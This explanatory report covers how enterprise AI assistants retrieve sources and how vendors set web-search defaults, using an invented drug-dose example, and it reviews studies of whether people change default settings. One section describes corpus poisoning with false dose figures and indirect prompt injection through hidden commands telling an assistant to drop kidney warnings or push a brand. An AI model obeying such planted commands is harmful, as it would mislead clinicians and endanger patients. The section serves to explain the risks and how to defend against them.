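# Retrieval sources and default settings in enterprise AI: effects on reliability and security

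## How an enterprise assistant finds its sources

An enterprise AI assistant is a chatbot that an organisation provides to its staff, usually under contract with a vendor such as Microsoft or OpenAI. Staff use it to summarise reports, find policies and check facts. The language model's training text stops at some date and leaves out the organisation's own files, so the assistant commonly finds documents and gives them to the model to answer from. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

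The information an enterprise assistant finds depends on which sources it searches, and those sources often depend on a default, the value a setting has when nobody has chosen one. For example, two hospitals could ask the same assistant the same question and get different answers because one copy searches the open web and the other searches a drug handbook.

The design, known as RAG, takes its name from a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system joined a retriever, which scores documents against a question and passes on the best few, to a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Its corpus (the collection it could search) was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million pieces of 100 words. They also showed that replacing the corpus updates the information available to the system without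 retraining. This is a large part of RAG's appeal, but it also means that anyone who can change the corpus can change the answers.

### From document to answer

Software does most of the work before anyone asks a question. It collects the documents, extracts their text, cuts it into passages and builds an index, a searchable copy of the corpus. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*, the company's service cuts files into passages of 800 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of one). Each passage overlaps the next by 400 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage will usually appear whole in the next. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), which describes a working system for regulatory compliance, reports passages of 500 to 800 tokens.

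The index can differ from the documents it was built from. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, removed all tables and infoboxes from Wikipedia before indexing it, and added the article's title to the start of every passage. This was sensible for trivia questions, but the same process would remove the dose tables from a drug handbook.

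Some systems first rewrite the user's question into a clearer search query. The retriever then scores the passages and keeps the top k. A reranker, a slower and more accurate model, may sort these candidates again. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) compares five open-source RAG systems. All five retrieve passages and generate an answer from them, but only two rewrite the query and three rerank. The researchers allowed the reranker up to 64 candidates and passed six passages to the model. OpenAI's service returns at most ten results by default, and developers can raise that limit to 50. The model therefore receives only a small part of a large corpus, and under the ten-result default it would not receive a correct passage ranked eleventh.

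Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the last step as

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where q is the question, D the corpus, R(q, D) the top k passages, P the developer's instructions, F the model and y the answer. In practice software joins these pieces into one long prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends bundling each passage with its source, web address and date, and asking the model for a citation with every claim. The model can still draw on what it learned in training. In one of the tests that Lewis and colleagues ran, their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly even when no retrieved document contained the answer.

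### How the retriever scores a passage

For example, a hospital pharmacist might ask an assistant for the maximum daily dose of tolvarine, a fictional drug, for an adult with poor kidney function. The retriever must give every passage d a score s(q, d) for this question q.

The older way counts words. BM25, the standard keyword formula, adds up a contribution from each term t in the question. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives it in this form:

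s_kw(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d)(k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/avgdl)]

IDF(t) = log[(N − n(t) + 0.5)/(n(t) + 0.5) + 1]

Here f(t, d) is how often the term t occurs in the passage d, |d| is the passage's length, avgdl is the average passage length, N is the number of passages, and n(t) is the number that contain the term. The constants k₁ and b are typically 1.5 and 0.75.

The IDF part gives rare words more weight. In an index of 10,000 passages, if the drug name "tolvarine" occurs in five and "dose" in 4,000, "tolvarine" has a weight of about 7.5 and "dose" about 0.9. The fraction limits how much repetition adds to the score. In a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.5. The length term keeps long passages from ranking higher just because they contain more words.

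BM25 needs exact matches, so a typing error or a synonym defeats it. Embedding search gets round this. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, a vector, placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Karpukhin and colleagues score a passage by the dot product of two such vectors:

s_emb(q, d) = E_Q(q) · E_P(d)

E_Q encodes the question as a vector, and E_P does the same for the passage. Because neither calculation needs the other, the system can compute all the passage vectors in advance. For example, a question might ask about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the passage that answers it uses the word "villain". Keyword search would struggle to match the two, but embedding search does so easily. On a set of real Google queries, embedding search put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for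 BM25. On another dataset BM25 did better, at 68.8% compared with 63.2%, probably in large part because the people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

Embeddings also don't distinguish exact terms well, which matters when someone searches for a drug by name. In an older test, Microsoft scored how well each method ordered its top three results, out of 100. Keyword search scored 79.2 and embeddings 11.7 on queries that were just keywords, but embeddings did better on queries about a concept, scoring 45.8 to keyword search's 39.0.

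Many systems therefore run both and combine the scores:

s(q, d) = α·s_emb(q, d) + (1 − α)·s_kw(q, d), with α between 0 and 1

The two scores are on different scales, so the system rescales each before combining them, typically so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (Bruch, Gai and Ingber, 2022) found that a few labelled queries are enough to choose a good value for the weight α. It also found that this weighted sum performs better than the main alternative, reciprocal rank fusion, which combines positions in the two result lists and ignores the distances between scores. OpenAI's service uses the rank method, with adjustable weights. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), which describes a biomedical question-answering system, reports a weight of 0.6 on BM25 and 0.4 on embeddings.

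The weight α given to the embedding score can decide which drug the pharmacist reads about. Suppose passage A, from the tolvarine entry, has a keyword score of 1.0 and an embedding score of 0.6. Passage B, which gives another drug's kidney limit in wording very close to the question, scores 0.2 and 1.0. With α at 0.5, A ranks first with 0.80 to B's 0.60, but with α at 0.8, B ranks first with 0.84 to A's 0.68. In Microsoft's own test, the hybrid scored 61.0 on keyword queries, well below keyword search alone, although Microsoft wrote that hybrid search "consistently brings out the best from both retrieval methods".

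These formulas all measure how closely a passage resembles a question, and none includes a term for whether the passage is true, how old it is or who wrote it.

### Three kinds of source

If the score ignores those things, the choice of corpus has to provide them. An assistant can search the live web, a stored copy of the web, or documents that the organisation owns or licenses.

Almost anyone can publish on the live web, including regulators, manufacturers and patients with blogs, and a search engine does most of the selecting. Microsoft says that Copilot, the assistant in its Microsoft 365 office software, turns the user's prompt into a query of a few words and sends it to Bing when web information would help. OpenAI's guide *Web search* explains how developers can restrict a search to as many as 100 named domains. "Live" refers to when the system searches, so the pages it finds may be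 a minute old or twenty years old.

Cached search uses pages that the vendor stored earlier and does not contact the live sites. The public still writes the pages, but the vendor's systems determine which ones to copy and when to copy them again. OpenAI says in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* that it guarantees no refresh schedule for any particular address. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar service that searches only Amazon's own index and cache and keeps the customer's request inside Amazon's systems. A main reason to use cached search is to keep queries away from outside search providers. However, a correction to a live page reaches the assistant only after the vendor copies the page again.

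Fewer people write the organisation's own files. They are mostly staff with permission to save to the right folder, though outsiders' emails and suppliers' documents can end up there too. The organisation selects what to index. For licensed material, such as a commercial drug reference, the organisation chooses the publisher, whose editors write and select the content. Documents range from a memo written this morning to a policy that nobody has opened in ten years. OpenAI warns that text from a removed file may still appear in search results for a short period.

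Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who could write or change it, and when it was copied. Lewis and colleagues listed it in 2020 among the unsolved problems of language models. Much of this record never reaches the user. When OpenAI's models cite a web page, OpenAI gives developers the page's address, its title and the citation's position in the answer. A reader can then see where the text came from, but not who could have edited it or how old the copy is.

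The vendor builds the options for which sources an assistant uses and chooses the default. An administrator, who runs the organisation's tenant (its separate account and configuration within the cloud service), can set a policy for everyone or for some groups. Users may also have a switch. In Copilot, it works only if the administrator has allowed web search.

### The pharmacist's three answers

In the tolvarine example, whose details are all invented, the pharmacist asks about the maximum dose in July. The national regulator's web page gave a maximum of 40 mg a day for adults with poor kidney function until June, when the regulator cut it to 30 mg. The hospital's formulary, its own list of approved drugs and doses, has a stricter limit of 20 mg, which the pharmacy committee last reviewed in November.

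| Source searched | Passage retrieved | Answer | What the pharmacist can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Regulator's page as it stands in July | 30 mg | A link; the page behind it shows 30 mg |
| Cached web | Vendor's copy of that page from April | 40 mg | The same link, perhaps with no copy date; the page behind it shows 30 mg |
| Hospital formulary | Entry from the November review | 20 mg | A file name; the review date only if someone stored it with the file |

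Each time, the model accurately reported the dose in the passage it read, so all three answers would pass a test for made-up information. The problem with the cached answer is hard to notice because the answer carries the regulator's name and a working link. The pharmacist discovers it only by opening the link and comparing the numbers. OpenAI, which offers cached search to some healthcare workspaces, says that users may have no separate indicator that it is on. It advises against using cached search where someone needs proof that a source was current.

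Some products show more about where an answer came from. Microsoft puts a Sources button under answers that used the web, and clicking it shows the exact query sent to Bing and the sources used. In one of Microsoft's examples, Copilot splits the reply under two headings, "From your company's data" and "From the web". Headings like these would let the pharmacist see which information came from the formulary and which came from the regulator's page.

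The formulary is the right source here because this hospital's doctors are supposed to follow it, but it is older than the regulator's change. If the regulator had cut the limit to 10 mg, the hospital's approved answer would have been double the safe maximum until the committee updated the formulary.

### False evidence and hidden instructions

An assistant can give a wrong answer without anyone intending harm. The 40 mg answer is out of date, though the text was correct when the vendor copied it. A clerk updating the formulary might also mistakenly type 200 mg instead of 20 mg, and the assistant would repeat the error with a citation to the hospital's own file.

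In corpus poisoning, an attacker causes a similar wrong number by placing a document in the corpus that leads the system to give the answer the attacker wants, for instance a paragraph putting the tolvarine limit at 80 mg. The paragraph has to resemble the question closely enough to reach the top k, and the model then has to base its answer on it. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), who propose a defence against such attacks in *TRIS*, write that poisoned passages of this type "encode a false fact, not an instruction".

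In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in a page or file, perhaps in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to leave out kidney warnings or recommend a certain brand. The model may follow the command as if the pharmacist had typed it. Retrieved passages and real instructions reach the model in the same prompt, and nothing about that prompt forces the model to treat the passages only as data.

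Attackers can combine corpus poisoning with prompt injection by planting a document that contains commands, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The difference between the two still matters for defence, because Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected prompts does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning. In the tolvarine case, a filter that looks for commands would find none in a sentence that only gives the wrong dose. Using a cached copy of the web does not remove either risk, since OpenAI warns that its stored pages can contain both inaccurate information and malicious instructions.

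## Which sources are switched on when the product arrives

From the first day, Microsoft 365 Copilot can usually read the files, emails and chats that the user already has permission to open, and search the live web through Bing. Web search is on by default in ordinary commercial tenants but off by default in Microsoft's clouds for US government customers.

Microsoft offers the assistant in two tiers. The paid one, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can draw on the organisation's own documents. Copilot Chat comes at no extra cost with many subscriptions, but Microsoft says its users can't retrieve the organisation's files, emails or chats in a prompt. Without web search, Copilot Chat can answer only from the model's training and whatever the user pastes in or uploads.

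### When the administrator does nothing

The main control is a policy called "Allow web search in Copilot", which an administrator can apply to everyone or to chosen groups. It arrives unconfigured, in which case Copilot in a commercial tenant follows an older policy on "additional optional connected experiences", a group of Office features that rely on online services. Web search is then on unless an administrator has disabled those features.

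| Cloud | Web search policy | Optional connected experiences policy | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Unconfigured | Unconfigured or enabled | On |
| Commercial | Unconfigured | Disabled | Off |
| US Government Community Cloud (GCC) | Unconfigured | Any value | Off |
| Either | Configured | Any value | As the administrator chose |

The older policy is a crude way to turn off web search, because it also restricts Copilot itself and several other Microsoft 365 features. It's also easy to confuse with users' own privacy setting for optional connected experiences in Word, Excel and Teams. Microsoft notes that the user setting has no effect on web search, so employees can't use it to keep Copilot off the web.

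An administrator who configures the web search policy can allow search everywhere, block it everywhere, or block it in Work mode while allowing it in Web mode and Copilot Chat. In Work mode, Copilot answers from the organisation's files. In June 2025 a customer using the third option complained, in a comment on a Microsoft event page by Gilbert (2025), that a new browser version of Copilot did not apply it. The customer reported that the web switch in the Work tab was on, although the Teams version still followed the policy. This is one customer's report about one release, but it suggests that checking the policy page alone may not be enough to confirm that search is blocked.

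Where the administrator allows web search, the user's own switch also starts on. If nobody at the pharmacist's hospital has ever opened the policy page, the tolvarine question can go to the web on the first day, although neither the pharmacist nor the administrator chose this. At a hospital in the government cloud where the administrator had also left the settings alone, the product would answer without using the web.

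### How the settings reached these values

At first, each user had to switch on web search. Microsoft announced the controls for it in November 2023, with the tenant's setting on and the user's setting off. In late March 2024, it switched the user's setting on as well, according to its notice to administrators, *Copilot responses improved with web content* (2024). Users saw a one-time banner about the change, with a link to the setting.

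The change applied to existing users as well as new ones. Microsoft made an exception for tenants where an administrator had already disabled the feature, but announced none for individual users who preferred to keep it off. Such an exception would have been hard to make, since users who had decided to leave the switch off looked the same as users who had never noticed it.

The administrator's controls changed next. In spring 2024, Microsoft advised that one checkbox in the admin centre was the only way to turn off web access in Copilot's chat, and that the privacy controls for optional connected experiences didn't work for this. By that autumn, those privacy controls could also turn it off. Microsoft's *Manage web searches in Copilot separately from optional connected experiences* (2024) announced the present policy for November and explained that the connected experiences policy would determine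 whether search was on until an administrator configured the new one. Customers happy with their current settings needed to do nothing, and Microsoft expected this to apply to most of those already using web search.

Copilot Chat users had no switch of their own during this period. Microsoft (2024) announced one in November 2024, postponed it in February 2025 and dropped the plan on April 1, saying only that it did so "after further review". Employees on the free tier therefore had whatever setting their administrator chose, or the default if the administrator hadn't chosen one.

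For government customers, by contrast, Microsoft shipped Copilot Chat with web search off unless an administrator explicitly enabled the policy. The rollout began in GCC in June 2025 and extended that year to the Defense Department's cloud and, in December, to GCC High, a more restricted cloud for agencies and related organisations with strict security requirements.

In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended the user setting for web results to the free tier, Copilot Chat, and moved it for everyone. The setting used to be in a menu inside the chat, and in 2024 Microsoft described turning it on and off between prompts. It is now in the advanced part of the personalisation settings and applies across the user's devices. This suits someone who never wants web results, but it is less convenient for a pharmacist who wants only the formulary for one question and the regulator's latest notice for the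 next.

The July change did not alter administrators' policies. The main later addition lets administrators exclude particular websites, but doesn't change whether search is on by default. Microsoft had withdrawn this option after an earlier release and listed it in September 2026 as rolling out.

### What Copilot sends to Bing

The short query that Copilot writes for Bing leaves out the user's account name and the tenant's identifiers. According to Microsoft, it contains the whole prompt only if the prompt is very short, and it doesn't include entire files.

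Words from a file can end up in the query Copilot sends to Bing. This can happen when someone uses Copilot in Word with a document open, or mentions a specific document in the prompt. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for a summary of an internal strategy document and whether another company, Fabrikam, has announced a similar approach. Copilot reads the document, identifies clean energy policy as its main theme and searches for "Fabrikam clean energy policy announcements". The document stays inside Microsoft 365, but its main theme and Fabrikam's name go to Bing. Microsoft also tells users that words in the query may come from a file they have uploaded.

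Removing identifiers mainly protects the identity of the person asking and doesn't necessarily remove names from the question. If an employee asks who their manager is and what public information exists about that manager, Copilot looks up the manager in the organisation's records and sends the name to Bing, even though the employee never typed it. In another example, a user asks what a coworker decided about shipping a product, and the query contains the coworker's name, the product and the word "decision". Microsoft explains that the answer comes entirely from internal data because the web has nothing relevant, but by then Copilot has already sent the query to Bing.

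For the tolvarine question, a query such as "tolvarine maximum dose kidney" would reveal little. The risk is higher if the pharmacist includes a patient's name, a rare diagnosis and a ward in the prompt, because Microsoft's description doesn't guarantee that Copilot will leave all of them out of the search query. An administrator can set up a rule that checks prompts for sensitive data before a search, but Microsoft (2026) says the rule works only once it has been configured.

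Different contract terms apply to the prompt and the Bing query. Microsoft is a data processor for the prompt and the answer, which means that it handles them on the customer's instructions, under its main privacy contract with business customers, the Data Protection Addendum. It is a data controller for the Bing query, which means that it decides how and why to use the data and has its own legal duties. Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* exclude "any use of Bing within a Product" from the addendum, so the query comes under Microsoft's privacy statement and an agreement between Microsoft and each individual user.

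Microsoft still promises to treat the queries as the customer's confidential information. It also promises not to share them with advertisers or use them to improve Bing, build advertising profiles or train its foundation models. These promises are in the product terms, which override the user agreement and the privacy statement if they conflict. However, Microsoft says the queries fall outside both its compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe.

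A hospital that chose Copilot because of those two commitments should check whether web search is on. The commitments cover most of what its staff type, but not the part that Copilot rewrites and sends to Bing.

### Why Microsoft recommends search and ships some customers without it

Microsoft argues that web search gives Copilot newer information than the model's training does. Parekh (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Web Search*, gives the example of a user asking the name of Seattle's new professional hockey team. Copilot gives the current name and links to check it when search is on, but relies on training data that may be old when search is off. Parekh makes the same point about quarterly earnings and regulatory changes, and advises customers to "default to keeping web search enabled" while using security groups to limit who has it.

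The argument is reasonable, and the regulator's June change to the tolvarine limit is the kind of news it applies to. But Parekh gives examples rather than measurements, so the post doesn't show how often search improves an answer at work, or how often it brings in a source that is worse than the organisation's own.

Parekh also recommends labelling sensitive files so that Copilot can't process them, logging queries, spot-checking the logs, and training staff to turn search off for sensitive tasks. Microsoft suggests doing much of this before a broad rollout. The default settings apply whether or not these precautions are in place, so an organisation that follows the advice has to act before its staff start using the product.

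For government customers, Microsoft prioritizes keeping data inside the cloud they have bought. Jones (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High*, explains that web grounding is off so that sensitive government data doesn't leave the cloud's compliance boundary. Jones adds that turning it on "where appropriate" will improve the answers. Microsoft (2024) gave the same reason for having it off in GCC and added that the setting was needed to meet US government requirements.

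Microsoft thinks that search makes answers better, but it accepts that for some customers this isn't worth sending queries outside the boundary. The default depends on which cloud the customer uses, which is only a rough guide to how sensitive the customer's data is. A private hospital on the commercial cloud gets the same setting as a furniture shop, even though it also has information that it must protect by law.

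A customer writing for a large healthcare organisation made a similar objection in the comments under Parekh's post. The customer accepted that the full prompt stays inside Microsoft 365 but argued that "the essence of the prompt is externalized" through the query. The customer also suggested that Microsoft would certify Copilot Chat under HIPAA if it fully trusted its own method of removing sensitive details. That suggestion is speculation about Microsoft's motives, but the objection about the query is sound because even a short query can disclose something about a patient.

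Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), written for the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, allowed limited use of Copilot with precautions and recommended privacy-friendly settings, including blocking access to Bing. Kimmijser (2026), writing for Microsoft in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reported that a reassessment had left the overall recommendation unchanged. A Dutch university can therefore use Copilot, but following the 2025 advice means reversing the commercial default, which allows access to Bing.

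These arguments are all about data leaving the organisation. Turning off web search also keeps false or malicious web pages out of the answers, but Microsoft doesn't give that as a reason for the government default. An administrator who reads only the official explanation could reasonably conclude that web search is only a privacy risk, and turn it on once the lawyers approve.

### What Google, Anthropic and Amazon ship

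Other vendors have made different choices. The table gives the starting values in the vendors' own documentation, with Microsoft's for comparison.

| Product and tier | Organisation's starting value | User's starting value once search is allowed | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, commercial | On, unless an administrator has disabled optional connected experiences | On | June to August 2026 |
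| Microsoft 365 Copilot, GCC | Off | On | June 2026 |
| Google Gemini Enterprise, no edition specified | Administrator's guide gives no value; developer reference gives off | On, according to the developer reference | May to September 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude, Team and Enterprise | Off until an Owner enables it | Member switches it on for a chat; the new Claude experience has no switch | October 2026 |
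| Amazon Quick, built-in agent, no tier specified | On | No separate value given | July and November 2026 |
| Amazon Quick, custom agents, no tier specified | Someone must configure it when creating the agent | No separate value given | July 2026 |

Anthropic requires the clearest decision from the organisation. Its *Enable and use web search* says that on Team and Enterprise plans an Owner, the most senior kind of administrator, must first enable search for the whole workspace. In the older interface, a member then switches it on from a menu when starting a chat. The "new Claude experience" has no such switch, and Claude searches when this would help. Members who don't want a search have to say so in the prompt each time. The Owner's decision therefore has a larger effect than it used to, because it now allows Claude to search without a member switching search on.

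Amazon Quick, Amazon's workplace assistant, creates a chat agent automatically when a customer signs up. The AWS document *System chat agent* lists web search among the features that work immediately. Agents that customers build themselves have web search only if someone configures it. The AWS guide to customising the built-in agent covers its tone, reference documents, blocked phrases and whether links are clickable, but describes no setting for turning web search on or off. Administrators can block chat altogether, but that disables more than web search.

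Google's default settings are the hardest to determine. *Configure the assistant*, the administrator's guide to Gemini Enterprise, explains how to turn on web grounding and how to set whether it starts on for each new query, but it doesn't give the initial state of either setting. In Google's developer reference, *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, leaving the type of web grounding unspecified has the same effect as disabling it. According to another Google reference page, the user's switch starts on once an administrator has enabled grounding.

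That would mean Gemini Enterprise is off by default for the organisation and, once approved, on by default for the user. But a developer reference describes what happens when software sends no value, and Google's setup page could send one when it creates a new assistant. The documentation therefore doesn't show which settings a new customer starts with, and an administrator would have to check.

Google also asks the administrator to choose which web index to search. The standard Google Search index doesn't meet Google's data residency rules, which control where data is kept, but a separate enterprise index does. Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for people who manage Google's cloud services, uses Google Search by default. Google's *Configure grounding for Gemini Cloud Assist* recommends this default for the most complete and current answers. It describes the enterprise index as a restricted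 subset of the web that may give poorer answers but suits finance, healthcare and the public sector, so a hospital that keeps the default is using the index Google considers less suitable for healthcare.

Other vendors' defaults also vary. Atlassian's assistant can search the web by default, while ServiceNow turns on every chat feature except web search. OpenAI also offers a choice between live pages and stored copies. The technology does not seem to require a particular default, since competing products with similar functions have different ones. Each vendor has weighed convenience against caution, and its customers start with the settings it chose.

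### Is a published default hidden?

Microsoft disclosed its commercial default, although critics sometimes call settings like these hidden. The company publishes the rule for unconfigured tenants, told administrators before it changed the user's switch in 2024, and showed users a banner. Copilot's chat shows the queries it sent to Bing, and administrators can search the logs.

Some customers have clearly found the information. Davenport's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) for NHS England's shared Microsoft tenant states that web content is on by default for all Microsoft 365 Copilot users. It also rules out using Copilot for clinical decisions, so the tolvarine question would be off limits there. But its entry on sharing personal data with other organisations is "N/A", although Microsoft calls itself an independent data controller for Bing queries, which can contain people's names.

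Careful readers can also misunderstand the setting itself. A 245-page assessment of Copilot by Statens It (2026), the Danish government's IT agency, describes web search as an optional function that users can turn on and off once an administrator has activated it. A reader would probably take this to mean that search is off by default. Microsoft's wording may have contributed, since its page describes what happens "if the IT admin enables web search", although it explains elsewhere that search is available when the administrator has configured nothing.

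Ordinary users see less than administrators do. Microsoft doesn't show web queries in the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint, and in chat they disappear after 24 hours. When an organisation has turned search off, Copilot may display a message that search is off and answers could be less relevant. Microsoft's user guide describes no similar warning, when search is on, that strangers may have written the sources. A user who wonders about the sources can open the list under an answer.

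"Hidden" fits Google's case somewhat better, since an administrator can read the whole setup guide without learning the starting value. A better criticism of Microsoft is that its default is easy to leave unexamined, but even that is hard to establish from the setting alone. An administrator who thought carefully about web search in 2024 and approved of it could follow Microsoft's advice and leave the policy unconfigured, which is how it would also be in an organisation where nobody had ever looked.

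## Whether administrators and users change the settings

To help tell whether people approve of a default or have just neglected it, researchers can change the default and record who changes it back. The strongest experiment of this kind involves browsers with either Google or Bing preset as the search engine.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited desktop users in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. In spring 2024, 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who searched often enough, used one search engine consistently and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of them used Google.

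The researchers asked some Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and walked them through the settings page. Only 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered other Google users $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and 81% accepted. The researchers then gave them no further payment or instructions about the setting. Among those who had made the change, Bing's average share of searches was still 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

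Almost everyone who had to choose picked Google, but changing the default for two days still had a large effect two months later. The researchers asked a sample of the people who had stayed on Bing why they had done so. Of those who answered, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

### Separating cost, inattention and belief

Some people stayed on Bing because they had come to like it, and others because they had forgotten about it. To estimate how much each reason mattered, Allcott and colleagues built a model of when someone leaves a default. In the model, a person who is paying attention switches if

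Δζ̃ + Δχ − σ(1 − δ) > 0

Here Δζ̃ is how much better people believe the alternative is than the default (negative if they think it is worse), and Δχ is the person's own taste for the alternative. σ is the one-off nuisance of switching, and δ is the weight a person gives to the next two weeks compared with the present two. Multiplying σ by (1 − δ) spreads the nuisance over all the time the person will spend with the new search engine.

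The model also includes a fraction φ of people who never pay attention and so keep the default whatever they think of it. The share of people using the alternative is then

s = (1 − φ) × S(Δζ̃ − σ(1 − δ))

where S turns the average advantage of switching into the share of attentive people who would switch. A small s can therefore come from inattention, a high switching cost or a low opinion of the alternative.

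The experiment could tell these apart because it treated its groups differently. Asking people to choose and guiding them through the settings removes inattention and most of the switching cost. Very few Google users switched under those conditions, so the estimated switching cost is close to zero, at 0.4 cents per two weeks.

To measure beliefs, the researchers offered another group of Google users money to try Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose between the two search engines. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of this group's searches, including those by people who had declined the money, compared with 2.5% among people who had chosen without trying it. Trying Bing had evidently changed some people's minds, and participants also rated it higher afterwards.

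The people who took the two-day payment never had to choose again. Bing's share in their group, including those who refused the money, settled at about 40%, compared with 22% among people who did have to choose again. Much of the difference comes from people who would have gone back to Google if asked. The model estimates from this gap that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, with a plausible range of 20% to 41%.

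A low rate of change is weak evidence of inattention, because people may prefer the default. Nearly 99% of Google users kept Google when the researchers asked them to choose. Inattention has little visible effect when the default is what people want, but a large one when it isn't. In the model, making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many would stay with a search engine they liked less.

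The experiment also tested how people respond to worse results. For some of the people who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. These people gave Bing lower ratings, but their later use of it fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance, though the data also fit a fall of up to 9 points. People can evidently notice that a source has got worse without changing the setting that selects it.

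Inertia may be stronger at work than in this experiment. Participants didn't sign up on employer-managed devices, and Allcott and colleagues note that they may therefore have underestimated how hard it is to change an institution's default. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of interface designs that push people towards AI features, gives examples where switching is harder than in a browser. The exercise app Strava added AI comments without a way to turn them off, and turning off an AI feature on Google Play was not permanent.

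Search engines are also easy to recognise, because their name is at the top of the page. The pharmacist asking about tolvarine might use an assistant for months without noticing whether its answers came from the web or the formulary, and so would have no reason to look for a setting to change.

### When people take a default as advice

In the early days of personal computers, Spool asked people to send in the file where Microsoft Word stored their settings, as described in *Do users change their settings?* Several hundred people did, and fewer than 5% of them had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Some people leave a setting alone because they trust whoever chose it.

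One of those settings was autosave, which protects a document if the computer crashes, and it was off. Nobody at Microsoft had decided that it should be, though the users Spool interviewed assumed that the company had a good reason. Spool guessed that it was to spare slow disks. Friends at Microsoft looked into it and found that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeroes as a placeholder, where zero meant off, and had never been told the real values.

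Spool's post is an informal account without a date, an exact sample size or published data. Participants had to find a file on their hard disk and email it, so they were probably better with computers than most Word users. The share of all users who changed something may therefore have been even lower. Unlike most participants, programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, often more than 40% of them. Administrators may be more like this group than like ordinary users, since configuring software is part of their job.

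However, technical knowledge doesn't always lead people to change settings. Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, surveyed 392 people about their home routers and how they set up new equipment. About a third of those with a background in information technology said they mostly accepted the defaults to get the equipment working quickly and would change them later if necessary. Among people without that background, 15% in the Chinese-language survey and 11% in the English one gave this reason. They more often said they didn't understand the technical terms.

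Ye and colleagues estimate that 91% of their participants' routers run on default settings. They counted a router as non-default only if its owner had configured it and said that they didn't simply keep the defaults. This assumes that technicians keep the defaults. It also relies on a question about new IT equipment in general, which people may have answered without thinking of their router.

The 91% counted as running on defaults can include people who changed both their administrator and Wi-Fi passwords. Among participants who had set up a router they owned, 86% in the Chinese-language survey and 79% in the English one had changed the administrator password, and even more had changed the Wi-Fi password. Setup screens commonly ask for these passwords, which may explain why people change them and leave the other settings alone.

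The sample also limits how far the estimate applies. The researchers sent the survey to their own contacts, who passed it on to others, and 321 of the 392 responses were to the Chinese-language version. A sample like this is reasonable for exploring habits, but it can't establish how many of the world's routers run on defaults.

Similarly, most participants in *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) had kept Google's default privacy settings, which record their web, app and YouTube activity. The paper also cites research in which people who started from preset privacy settings understood their choices less well.

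### ChatGPT's model picker

The nearest figures for an AI product concern which model answers, rather than which sources the product searches. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures on the use of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The share of users who used one on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the paid Plus plan (Altman, quoted in Willison, 2025).

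Users previously had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, had a router that switched to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it (Fortune, 2025). The increase in reasoning use may not measure how many people had wanted reasoning but failed to find the menu.

That reading doesn't follow from the numbers, because they include everyone whose questions the router sent to a reasoning model, whether or not they wanted one. The launch of a heavily advertised model may also have drawn in people with harder questions, and OpenAI had no comparison group that kept the old menu. The figures from before the change are better evidence of how often users change settings. When free users had to select reasoning manually, fewer than one in a hundred did so on a given day. Some of the others may not have known about the option, and some probably wanted a quick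 answer.

Four months later, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan, according to a December 11 release note reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Those users again had to select reasoning by hand. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience, The Decoder reports. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

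The router had also sent messages showing signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. Removing it also ended this protection, although OpenAI argued that the new default model scored better on safety tests. Users who had never opened the model menu got both changes without choosing either.

### What many experiments show together

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared preselecting an option with leaving people to select it themselves. The average effect of preselection was 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, it raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

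The 58 results varied widely. Forty-six showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that people chose the option less often when it was the default. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions than on environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation, as Spool's Word users did, or as the status quo.

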